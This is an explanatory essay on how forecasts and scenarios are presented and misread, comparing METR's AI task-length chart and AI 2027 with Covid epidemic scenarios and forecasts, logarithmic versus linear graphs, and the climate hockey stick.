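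Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The accelerating measures also cover mostly programming and mathematics, which are easy to check and which companies train on most. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Its record from before reasoning models is also only a year long, so its steady line could reflect either a real difference or too little data. Epoch's test supports a recent acceleration, but it did not consider an S-curve, because none of its eight shapes levels off at a ceiling.

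### Forecasts that bend upwards

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known forecast of faster-than-exponential growth. In such a forecast each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds 40 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of them. The size of that percentage is close to a guess, and the forecast depends on it. These dates all start from Opus 4.5, with a first doubling of four months:

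| Each doubling, compared with the last | Working month (5.1 doublings) | About 2.5 working years (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | January 2027 | May 2027 |
| 10% shorter | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| Same length | August 2027 | March 2029 |
| 10% longer | December 2027 | March 2031 |
| 20% longer | June 2028 | July 2034 |

The first target moves by 17 months and the second by more than seven years. All five curves would look much alike on today's data.

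AI 2027 has had a mixed record. In August 2025 a commenter under tdo's posts pointed out that its upward-bending line reached four hours at 80% success by the end of that year, while GPT-5 then stood at 25 minutes. The line was too high for 2025, since Opus 4.5 managed little more than four hours even at 50%. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic this November put AI's effect on the pace of research several months ahead of the scenario. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speedup. Kwa and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. This evidence is a reason to take upward-bending curves seriously, but it doesn't show how sharply they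 bend.

### Benchmarks and the workplace

Naam objects to all of these forecasts. He found that benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and that AI 2027's projections were more than 110 times both companies' figures. He estimated that the strongest models available on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

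Those last ratios look too high. METR's working week is about 40 hours, presumably at its usual 50% success rate, which would mean roughly seven to ten hours at 80%. That is close to the nine hours Naam used for OpenAI's model in the 33-fold comparison, and far below 26.7. His critics question his choice of the Epoch index, and that choice weakens his case here because converting the index into hours beyond 16 relies on a part of METR's scale that METR called unreliable.

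Another objection is that some jobs in the companies' records may be impossible, for instance because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. If 15% are, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would come out about 5.5 times too short, but the 50% horizon only about 1.5 times. If 20% were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

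OpenAI's own figures fit this pattern. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, 15 to 20 times shorter than the working week METR estimates, so the gap at 50% is roughly half as wide as at 80%. Impossible jobs would produce that difference, but so would agents that are less consistent on real work.

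The success rate also depends on the mix of jobs. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming jobs on the software that runs the models. A company that moved from an even split between these to three-quarters checks would see its success rate rise from 52% to about 66% with the same AI. A shift toward harder jobs could hide progress, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of work inside the company, said that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. This weakens Naam's finding that the internal horizon grew slowly from June to October.

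His critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Even if all these objections are right, a company can still truthfully announce, as OpenAI did in September, that it has an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled person days, while its agents reach 80% success only on jobs of about 15 minutes.

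### Putting a forecast to the test

A forecast is easiest to judge if its author wrote down the measure, the date and a range beforehand. Cotra did this in January 2026, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. METR's November figure of about a working week is close to the top of that range and well below Cotra's revised guess in March, although the tasks changed in between, which makes both comparisons less reliable.

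Forecasts can also overestimate progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled having seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The doubling time had shortened to about 135 days, from about 185 in 2024, but there had been no large jump. Misses like these, a factor of three or four within a year, indicate the uncertainty of the next forecast better than the interval around a fitted line does.

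If a curve has no written record, analysts can use Epoch's method instead. They hide the later data, fit each shape to the earlier data and see which best predicts the hidden data. METR publishes the data needed to do this. Analysts should keep the tasks fixed, or report the old and new task collections separately, so that a change of tasks is not mistaken for a change in the rate of progress.

It also helps to give the date under several curve shapes, as in the table above, and to stop extending the line where the dates differ too much for the decision at hand. An official can use almost any of the curves to plan next year's budget for AI testing, but cannot use the chart to predict what AI will do in 2031.

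*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, advises governments to use forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and to agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider. One suggested event is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. An official who adopts that trigger has to say whose projects count and how often the AI must succeed. At 80% success, two weeks of work is three or four doublings of task length beyond what METR's figures imply for its own tasks, and about eight beyond the horizon Naam found inside OpenAI.

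## Telling a scenario from a forecast: the pandemic curves

Epidemic planners used scenarios long before anyone advised governments to do the same with AI. In 2020 their curves moved from planning documents to television, where viewers also saw a schematic drawing, forecasts and daily counts. Most of these graphs had a similar hump and showed the date along the bottom. Much of the later anger came from people judging a drawing or a scenario as though it were a forecast.

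### A drawing with no data behind it

The "flatten the curve" graph shows a tall, early hump for an outbreak without measures such as school closures, and a low, late hump for an outbreak with them. It first appeared in 2007, in guidance on pandemic influenza from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC numbered three aims on the graph: delaying the peak to allow time for a vaccine, lowering the peak, and reducing total cases. Boumans (2021), in *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, traced the graph's shape to equations published in 1927, so neither hump records a real outbreak.

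In February 2020 Rosamund Pearce, a data journalist at The Economist, redrew the pandemic curves without the numbers. She kept the original shapes because she knew readers tend to take any chart for a precise prediction. Drew Harris, a population health educator, then added a dotted line for the capacity of the health system and posted his version on Twitter. Hamilton (2021) writes in *‘Flatten the curve’ was everywhere, but it didn’t change people’s pandemic attitudes* that the popular versions left out the point that precautions could also reduce the total number of infections. Readers could easily conclude that precautions would only make the same people fall ill later.

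The simplest epidemic model shows why that is wrong. It divides the population into a share s who can still catch the disease, a share i who are infectious, and the rest, who have recovered or died. New infections occur at the rate βsi, and infectious people recover or die at the rate γi. The reproduction number R₀ = β/γ is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Dividing one rate of change by the other and integrating gives, for an outbreak that starts with a handful of cases:

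i = 1 − s + ln(s) / R₀

Infections peak when each case infects, on average, one other person, which happens when s = 1/R₀. With R₀ at 2.4, 42% of people are still susceptible at the peak, and the formula puts the infectious share at 22%. If people cut their contacts enough to bring R₀ down to 1.5, the peak is 6%. Setting i to zero gives the share of people infected by the end, which the same cut in contacts lowers from 88% to 58%. The peak therefore drops by more than two-thirds, and total infections by about a third.

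The formula also shows what happens when the measures end. If the measures hold the reproduction number at 1.5, the epidemic leaves 42% of people susceptible. When normal contact resumes, each case infects 2.4 × 0.42, or almost exactly one other person, so there is no second wave. If stricter measures hold the number at 1.2, only 31% of people catch the disease in the first wave, but each remaining case infects 1.65 others once the measures stop, and the epidemic starts again.

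Both humps in the drawing come down because the virus runs out of people to infect, but the real curves fell in the spring of 2020 because people stayed apart. An antibody survey of more than 100,000 people in England found that about 6% had caught the virus by July, so nothing guaranteed that infections would keep falling. Boumans suspects that the bell shape led politicians to think of Covid as a wave that would subside by itself. He concludes that a model without immunity would describe the disease better, but the 1927 equations also produce the fall if β drops when people stay at home. The drawing is misleading because it holds β fixed along each curve.

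The drawing's effect on behaviour is hard to establish. Nan Li and Amanda Molder of the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 500 American adults in July and August 2020, and 74% had seen it. Those who had were no more willing to keep their distance from others, and no more likely to think that society could control the pandemic. But more than 70% of all respondents said they were very likely to keep their distance, which left little room for a difference. Li and Molder also could not choose who saw the drawing, as they could have in an experiment. They found only one difference, which was that people who knew the drawing relied less on their trust in scientists when judging whether the pandemic was controllable. Li took this as a sign that it had helped them reason for themselves, but people who follow the news closely may both see more charts and rely less on trust.

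### Report 9 and its conditions

Imperial College's scenarios came from a much more detailed model. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces across Great Britain and the United States. They assumed an R₀ of 2.4 and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They also had to guess how people would behave, for instance that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate and half of their households would quarantine. These are their results for Great Britain, where hospitals could provide about 5,000 intensive-care beds in an emergency:

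| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 | at least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, distancing for everyone, closed schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 |
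| Suppression: all of these measures | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

For the United States, the first scenario gave 2.2 million deaths and the second 1.1 to 1.2 million. The mitigation measures last about three months. The suppression figures cover two years. During that time, the government imposes distancing whenever weekly intensive-care cases pass a threshold and lifts it when they fall, so distancing is in force for two-thirds to nine-tenths of the period. The suppression figures vary with the threshold and are lowest when governments act earliest.

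Ferguson and colleagues called the absence of any response "unlikely", since people would change their behaviour without being told to. But they also wrote that, without any response, they "would predict" 510,000 deaths. A newspaper that shortened this to "scientists predict 510,000 deaths" left out only that condition. The figure was a baseline for showing how many lives the other policies would save.

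Simple arithmetic is enough to check that figure. In the simulation 81% of people catch the virus, a little below the simple model's 88%. Multiplying 81% by 65 million people and a 0.9% risk of death gives about 470,000. The total changes fairly little with R₀, from 410,000 deaths at 2.0 to 550,000 at 2.6. It depends more on the fatality rate, whose 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4% would put deaths anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000. But Ferguson and colleagues gave a single number.

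In the mitigation scenarios, adding school closures to the best package lowered peak demand for beds by 69% instead of 67%, but prevented only 29% of deaths instead of 49%. The equation above helps to explain this result, because more people were still susceptible when the measures ended after three months.

### The "under 20,000" testimony

On 25 March 2020, two days after Boris Johnson announced the lockdown, Neil Ferguson told a House of Commons committee that deaths in the UK might stay below 20,000. The Washington Times (2020) called this a "startling turnaround" from 500,000. Ferguson replied that he had not revised his estimates. In a statement reprinted in ForexLive's *Neil Ferguson coronavirus lethality estimates remain unchanged* (2020), he said that the virus now looked slightly more transmissible than before and just as lethal, and that the lower figure assumed very intensive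 social distancing.

The tables in Report 9, published nine days before the testimony, support him. Several of the suppression scenarios had fewer than 20,000 deaths. The policy had since changed, so a different row of the table applied. On 28 March the Washington Times quoted a science writer who gave this explanation, listing 500,000 deaths for doing nothing, 260,000 for mitigation and 20,000 for suppression.

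But the testimony turned the lower number into a forecast, because the government had by then imposed the measures that number assumed. Deaths passed 20,000 within weeks. By the end of June, about 40,000 people in the UK had died within 28 days of a positive test, and some 55,000 death certificates mentioned Covid. But the testimony was accurate about intensive care. Johns reports in *J-IDEA’s Neil Ferguson tells MPs lockdown can help NHS manage coronavirus* that Ferguson expected demand to peak in two to three weeks and the health service to cope. Demand peaked around 12 April, within capacity.

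According to The London Economic, Ferguson attributed about half of the shortfall in predicted deaths to underestimating how far the epidemic had got, partly because surveillance had missed 1,500 to 2,000 infections arriving from Italy and Spain. He attributed the rest to care homes, where about half the deaths occurred and which the modellers had assumed the government would shield. The tables again show how much the starting point mattered. Deaths stayed below 20,000 only in scenarios where the government acted at 60 to 100 new intensive-care cases a week, or at 200 if R₀ was no higher than 2.2. An audit of intensive-care units in England, Wales and Northern Ireland counted about 200 Covid patients by 20 March and about 775 a week later, so Britain locked down after passing the latest trigger in the tables, 400 cases a week. With all the measures in place, that trigger gave 39,000 deaths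 at an R₀ of 2.4 and 48,000 at 2.6.

In June, Ferguson told the same committee that the epidemic had been doubling every three to four days before lockdown and that acting a week earlier would have at least halved the final death toll, according to PoliticsHome. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later accepted a similar figure for England's first wave. Report 9's R₀ of 2.4 corresponds to a doubling about every five days. At that rate infections grow about sevenfold in a fortnight, compared with sixteenfold if they double every three and a half days.

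### The dispute over Imperial's code

Imperial didn't publish the model's code with the report. It released a tidied version in the spring, after Ferguson had described the original as thousands of lines of undocumented code. Software engineers had many criticisms. One, a pseudonymous former Google engineer writing on the blog Lockdown Sceptics, objected that the program could give different answers from the same starting settings, and concluded that its results were worthless.

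That is a defect because it makes mistakes hard to find. Its effect on the conclusions depends on the size of the differences. The simulation includes chance events, so modellers expect runs to differ and average the results. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher who runs a service for checking scientific code, reran the Report 9 scenarios on the released version. The University of Cambridge reports that his figures mostly differed from the published ones by less than 5%, while results for the policies in the table differ by factors of two to more than fifty. Eglen used summary scripts that Ferguson supplied and did not review the epidemiology, so his check shows that the program produces the published numbers but not whether the assumptions were right.

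In 2021 a team from Amsterdam, London and Poznań reproduced the original results exactly, though only on Microsoft's cloud computers and not on a Linux machine. The team also tested the model's assumptions. With advice from Imperial, it narrowed the program's 940 inputs down to 19 that mattered, varied them within plausible limits and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. The inputs varied by about 20% around their averages, but predicted deaths varied by 61% in the stricter scenario and 39% in the looser one, so the model magnified the uncertainty two- to threefold. Three inputs accounted for at least half of the variation in predicted deaths: how long a person is infected before becoming infectious, how well distancing works, and how quickly people with symptoms isolate.

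In the stricter scenario, the average across the runs was almost double Report 9's 8,700 deaths, and some runs gave five or six times as many, but real deaths exceeded the totals in nearly all the runs. The bias was therefore towards too few deaths, the opposite of what most of the program's critics alleged. The suppression results are also much more sensitive to the inputs than those for the do-nothing scenario. Raising R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 adds about a third to the 410,000 deaths in the do-nothing scenario but more than doubles the lowest suppression figure, from 5,600 to 12,000. With a range beside each number, ministers could have seen which ones they could rely on.

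Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran the model in Edinburgh and found that it would have forecast the first wave well with an R₀ of about 3.5, far above the range that Ferguson and colleagues had tried. They agreed that no mitigation policy would have kept deaths below 200,000 without a vaccine. In Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, a spokesperson said this confirmed that the modelling was robust. The rerun confirmed the case against mitigation, but it also showed that the suppression scenarios had assumed the virus spread more slowly than it did.

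Nobody can check the 510,000 figure directly, because every rich country did something to slow the virus. Its most important assumption, the fatality rate, has held up. An antibody survey in England, also run by Imperial, put the rate at 0.9%. Over the two years that the suppression scenarios cover, the UK recorded more than 180,000 deaths with Covid on the certificate, well above the highest suppression figure of 120,000 and below the 250,000 for mitigation. Britain followed neither policy consistently, lifting restrictions and reimposing them late. It also faced a more transmissible variant and, from December 2020, had vaccines.

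### Forecasts that somebody vouched for

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts rather than scenarios. On 26 March 2020 it expected about 81,000 American deaths over the next four months, with a range from 38,000 to 162,000. White House officials cited its work, and it revised the figure every few days. By 8 April the forecast had fallen to about 60,400 deaths by early August. Commentators who opposed the restrictions took the drop as proof that the experts had exaggerated. The actual toll passed 60,000 on 29 April and reached about 155,000 by early August.

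The error came from IHME's method, which at first fitted a symmetrical bell curve to daily deaths instead of simulating infections. IHME judged the curve's shape from places where deaths had already peaked, initially only Wuhan. On a symmetrical curve, half of all deaths come before the peak. About 30,000 Americans had died by the time daily deaths levelled off in mid-April, so the curve implied a total of about 60,000. But deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen, because American restrictions were looser than Wuhan's. On 4 May IHME added a model of transmission and nearly doubled its forecast, from about 72,000 to about 134,000.

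IHME's stated ranges were also too narrow. Roman Marchant and colleagues compared its forecasts for each state with the deaths reported the next day. On some days, deaths in about 70% of states fell outside the 95% range, when about 5% should have. This test takes only a day, so anyone relying on a frequently updated forecast can run it before the long-range figure matters.

### The British slides of autumn 2020

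Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, showed a scenario on television on 21 September 2020. He said that if cases kept doubling every seven days, there would be about 50,000 a day by mid-October and more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. He added that this was not a prediction. Confirmed cases averaged about 16,000 a day in mid-October, and newspapers treated the gap as a failed forecast. Deaths averaged more than 400 a day in mid-November, twice the scenario's figure, but that received far less attention.

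The slide of 31 October had a more serious fault, because the inputs to its curves were about three weeks old. It appeared when Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, and it showed four research groups' scenarios for a winter without further restrictions. The highest, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, peaked at about 4,000 deaths a day, roughly four times the toll on the worst days of April. The slide accurately described the curves as preliminary scenarios, but Carl Heneghan of Oxford and Daniel Howdon of Leeds pointed out that the highest curve already stood at about 1,000 deaths a day on 1 November, when the real average was below 300.

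The government never corrected the 4,000 figure, although press reports often confused it with figures on other slides that were corrected. Those slides projected hospital admissions and deaths over the following six weeks. After the briefing, officials found an error and lowered the upper limit for deaths in early December from 1,500 a day to 1,000. News of the change spread only after Parliament had voted for the lockdown. On 5 November the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the government for quoting data without promptly publishing the sources and assumptions, and warned that this could confuse the public and damage confidence in official figures.

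Daily deaths eventually peaked at about 1,300 in January 2021, after one lockdown, during another and with a new variant spreading. That peak therefore neither refutes nor supports a scenario for a winter without restrictions. The fair test, available on the day, was to compare the start of the curve with the current count. The same test works on AI scenarios. One commenter, for example, compared AI 2027's curve with GPT-5's measured time horizon.

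### Counts that rise with testing

Suppose a city tests 1,000 people for the virus and 10% are positive, then tests 3,000 the next month and 5% are positive. Confirmed cases rise from 100 to 150 even though infections may be falling.

In Britain the effect was large enough to reverse the comparison between the two waves of 2020. At the spring peak, when laboratories tested few people outside hospitals, they confirmed about 5,000 cases a day. Government scientists later estimated that about 100,000 people a day had been catching the virus. In early October laboratories were confirming about 14,000 cases a day across the UK. The Office for National Statistics estimated about 28,000 new infections a day in England, using swabs sent to randomly chosen households whether or not anyone felt ill. Confirmed cases were already nearly three times as high as at the spring peak, but infections were probably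 less than half as high.

Case counts depend on how many people are tested, so the claim that rising cases were only an effect of more testing was plausible, but it was sometimes wrong. When Donald Trump made it in June 2020, the share of American tests that came back positive was starting to climb. It rose from about 5% to about 8% in a month, and hospital admissions rose too. If testing had increased but disease had not, the share would have fallen. The share is also an imperfect guide, because it falls when healthy people start getting tested for travel or work. Random sampling avoids both problems, but few countries paid for it, and several wrote case rates into law as triggers for restrictions.

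Deaths are harder to miss, but agencies still have to define them. Until August 2020 Public Health England counted anyone who died after ever testing positive, even if they had recovered months earlier. Heneghan and a colleague spotted this fault in July. Counting only deaths within 28 days of a positive test cut the UK total by more than 5,000, to about 41,000. Heneghan was one of the sceptics of the restrictions, who later built much of their case on official data.

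### How people read the two scales

Newspapers and health agencies plotted these counts on both linear and logarithmic axes, and researchers used the chance to test what readers made of them. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents the American death toll up to 18 April 2020, assigning each person at random to one of the two scales. They asked in which of two successive periods deaths had risen more, then asked a similar question about an invented disease. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave 99 Lithuanian students invented case curves for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. The students had to read values and compare increases, then say which of the other two countries the Czech curve was more likely to follow.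 The shares who answered correctly were:

| Question | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| When did US deaths rise more? (Romano and colleagues) | 84% | 41% |
| The same for an invented disease (Romano and colleagues) | about 92% | about 10% |
| How many new cases on a given day? (Melnik-Leroy and colleagues) | 86% | 42% |
| When did daily cases rise more? (Melnik-Leroy and colleagues) | 95% | 42% |
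| Which country will the curve follow? (Melnik-Leroy and colleagues) | 60% | 96% |

In the first experiment, people who saw the logarithmic graph did worse than if they had guessed between the two periods. Their curve was flattening, so the later and larger increase looked smaller. In the Lithuanian study, people who saw the logarithmic graph often read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it was about 300. Computer science students did no better than language students.

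A logarithmic axis works better than a linear one for predicting future cases while growth is still exponential. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers underestimated growth most on a linear chart whose axis ran up to 10,000, which made the early rise look flat. With a logarithmic axis, their estimates were close for the slowest-growing outbreak, which grew 31% a day, and too low for faster ones.

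Another result from the American experiment seems to contradict this. Romano and Sotis (2020), in *People do not understand logarithmic graphs used to visualize COVID-19*, report that both groups overestimated deaths a week ahead. The group shown the logarithmic chart predicted 71,250 and the group shown the linear chart predicted 63,429, while the true figure was 54,256. But by then growth was no longer exponential. The toll was rising by a little over 2,000 deaths a day, close to a straight line on a linear chart, so readers who extended that line did fairly well. The better scale for prediction is the one on which current growth forms a straight line, and readers can't tell which that is unless they see both.

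The evidence that the scale changes people's opinions is weaker. Romano and colleagues reported that people who saw the linear chart wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but were less keen on closing them in the first place and on wearing masks. The two randomly assigned groups did not differ significantly on any of these. The differences appear only after adjusting for factors including how well people had understood the chart, which the scale affected. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a spurious difference.

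In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 2,500 Canadians in early April to see a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. Support for confinement and expectations about when it would end were essentially the same in all three groups. The result may not apply to a less familiar subject, because 54% already gave confinement the maximum score and most people had been seeing such charts for weeks.

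In LSE's *The public doesn’t understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), the American experimenters advised media and governments to use a linear scale, or at least to show both. Showing both is better, ideally with a few lines of explanation, since a short lesson reduced the Lithuanian students' errors on each scale. The same applies to METR's chart. Its logarithmic axis makes it easier to see whether the doubling is continuing, while a linear axis would make it easier to see how many hours separate the latest model from the previous one.

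## Tracing how one graph comes to carry a policy argument

In 2001 a reader could learn about the thousand-year temperature curve from the original paper, a summary for governments or a newspaper, and the claim was different in each. Within a year, accounts of METR's chart differed in a similar way. Comparing the wording in each source shows what people left out as they passed the graph on.

### The hockey stick, 1999 to 2006

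The title of the 1999 paper ends with "Inferences, Uncertainties, and Limitations". In the abstract, Mann and colleagues wrote that the uncertainties prevented decisive conclusions about the years before 1400. They concluded with "moderately high levels of confidence" that the 1990s were the warmest decade, and they ended the paper by asking for more data. The University of Massachusetts issued a press release whose headline called 1998 the warmest year of the millennium, and Mann and colleagues linked to it from the paper's web page.

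Ten months later, in his State of the Union address of January 2000, President Clinton said that according to scientists "the 1990s were the hottest decade of the entire millennium", then went straight on to greenhouse gas emissions. He left out the confidence level and the restriction to the Northern Hemisphere. The IPCC published its version a year later.

Governments approved the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* in Shanghai in January 2001. Its first figure pairs global thermometer readings since 1860 with the thousand-year curve. In the main text, the IPCC kept the most important qualifications. It wrote that in the Northern Hemisphere the twentieth century's warming was "likely" the largest of any century in the past 1,000 years, and that the 1990s were "likely" the warmest decade. It defined "likely" as a 66–90% chance.

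The caption is less careful. It mentions the larger uncertainties of earlier times but states, without "likely", that the rate and duration of twentieth-century warming were much greater than in any of the previous nine centuries. Mann and colleagues had put the limit of knowledge at 1400, but the IPCC's bullet point on the reconstruction puts it 1,000 years ago. The summary also shows only one reconstruction, although a chapter of the full report, with Mann among its lead authors, compared several.

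A news report carried by Scoop, a New Zealand website, then said that new analyses "show" that the twentieth century's temperature increase "is the largest" of the past 1,000 years. The IPCC had written that the analyses "indicate" this was "likely".

In the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore showed a thousand-year curve, without an error band or its makers' names, to dismiss the idea that the Middle Ages were as warm as today. He credited it to the ice cores of the glaciologist Lonnie Thompson, but McIntyre pointed out the following year that it was the hockey stick joined to thermometer readings. In his lecture slides *Paleoclimate Reconstructions*, Bradley later asked his audience to note the title of the 1999 paper.

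### METR's chart, from a thread to the Senate

METR's chart lost its qualifications faster, and METR itself dropped some of them. On 19 March 2025 it announced its results in a thread on X that opened with a kind of "Moore's Law for AI agents", in which the length of tasks AIs can do doubles about every seven months. That opening didn't mention software or the 50% success rate. The paper's original title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, didn't mention software either, and METR added the word "Software" later. Newspapers that compared the chart with Moore's law were repeating a comparison METR had already made.

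In an early critique, *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the paper's care but complained that METR's blog and tweets had dropped its qualifications. They also noted that the example tasks printed beside the axis of the famous version, such as counting the words in a passage, didn't appear in the paper. METR did specify "software tasks" when it posted a follow-up in July, but an account called AISafetyMemes passed this on without the word "software". Orban (2025), in *Jolting Hypothesis Confirmed*, cited the result as support for his own theory of faster-than-exponential growth.

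AI 2027, published two weeks after METR's paper, turned the trend into a story. Kokotajlo and colleagues extended METR's time horizons as one of two ways to estimate when an AI that could replace programmers would arrive. They then described events month by month, with one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. That May, Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Readers could easily miss that some of its dates came from a fitted line with a wide error range.

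Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, used the chart in talks. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he called the curve "incredibly straight" and said that extending it would mean human level in five years. He added that nobody can predict the future and that the chart covered a particular kind of task. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*, he made a narrower claim at a Montréal conference, that AI would reach human level "for programming tasks" in five years.

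"Human level" was Bengio's label. The best model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. At seven months per doubling, that horizon would double 8.6 times in five years, a 380-fold increase. A model would then have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person a little over two working months. Whether that counts as human level is a further judgment that can't be read off the chart.

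Investors took up the chart too. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, by a contributor to METR's task collection, quotes a January 2026 article in which two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia expected agents to do a day's work "reliably" by 2028 and a century's by 2037. The contributor concluded that the chart had helped the AI industry more than the public, and regretted having worked on it. A commenter replied that AI's abilities depend on the size of the models and the data and computing power that go into them, whatever anyone wants, and that several of the models on the chart had come out before METR published it.

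Press coverage was mixed. In a New York Times report reprinted by The Star, Kevin Roose explained that the tasks covered only programming and AI research, and that the chart didn't measure how many jobs AI could displace. But he introduced it as a measure of how long agents could work before getting stuck, which is the most common misreading, and he said agents could complete the tasks "reliably".

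By February 2026 the chart had reached the US Senate. According to the Congressional Record (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders said on 25 February that "the length of tasks" AI can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. He didn't mention software, the 50% success rate or that task length is measured by how long the tasks take humans. He ended by announcing a bill to ban new AI data centres.

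That was one sentence in a long speech. Sanders also cited $670 billion of planned spending on data centres, AI executives' own predictions about jobs, a Stanford study of young workers and a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with warnings from experts and industry leaders. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown, including from Bengio and Sanders, before the subject reached American front pages in the summer. The timing is consistent with their account, but the speech suggests that the chart was one supporting fact among many.

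METR's staff have complained about how people use the chart. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR saying that people are "reading too much into the graph". Thomas Kwa told MIT Technology Review that he expected the caveats to be lost in the hype whatever METR did. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, he accepted that much of the criticism was a fair response to misinterpretations, but stood by the slope of the long-run trend and the forecast of a one-month horizon by about 2030.

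### Why these graphs and not others

Both graphs use familiar units, degrees and hours of work, although METR's hours are less straightforward than they look. The Epoch Capabilities Index illustrates the disadvantage of lacking such a unit. In July 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin said the index was the single number he cared about most, yet in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) he called METR's chart "maybe the most-watched graph in AI".

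Showing a single line also helps a graph carry a policy argument. The IPCC chapter that compared several reconstructions showed the uncertainty better, but few people remember its graph. The climate scientist Jerry Mahlman nicknamed the single curve the "hockey stick", which let people argue about it without having seen it. METR's straight line on a logarithmic axis is less distinctive, but the comparison with Moore's law lets people argue about it in the same way.

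METR also added a point with each major model until May 2026, which gave journalists a new story every few weeks. But these updates lead readers to focus on the latest point. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope instead. The hockey stick had no comparable updates, though each record-warm year gave people a reason to show it again.

Finally, neither graph had a serious rival for its purpose when it appeared. Earlier temperature reconstructions rarely covered a whole hemisphere for a thousand years, and most AI tests stopped being useful once models got nearly everything right.

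These explanations are plausible, but they come from looking at graphs that became famous. Testing them would require counting the obscure graphs that also have a familiar unit and a single line, and there are probably thousands.

### A number that holds still

A range of numbers can also serve as a reference point in policy. In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs, a Dutch researcher on scientific uncertainty, and three colleagues studied estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. An American panel put it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1979, and the IPCC kept that range throughout its 1990s assessments, even though the models changed greatly. In 1990, for example, model results ran from 1.9 to 5.2 °C.

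Van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an "anchoring device". Modellers, advisers and negotiators could all work with it while meaning somewhat different things by it, and changing it would have caused more confusion than a small improvement justified. The range stayed the same for sixteen years partly because of this social role, so its stability was weaker evidence for it than it seemed.

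Negotiators needed an estimate of climate sensitivity to turn a temperature target into a limit on carbon dioxide. If S is the sensitivity, a concentration C eventually warms the world by S × log₂(C/280), where 280 parts per million is the level before industrialisation. Solving for 2 °C gives a limit of about 705 parts per million if S is 1.5, but 381 if S is 4.5. A fixed range let negotiators see how much the uncertainty affected that limit. The hockey stick was never used this way, because no treaty target depended on the temperature in 1100.

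People have started to anchor on METR's "seven months" figure. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months, but Sanders was still using seven in February. Seven months was a fair figure for the long-run trend but out of date for the recent one, and few listeners would have known that the two trends differed.

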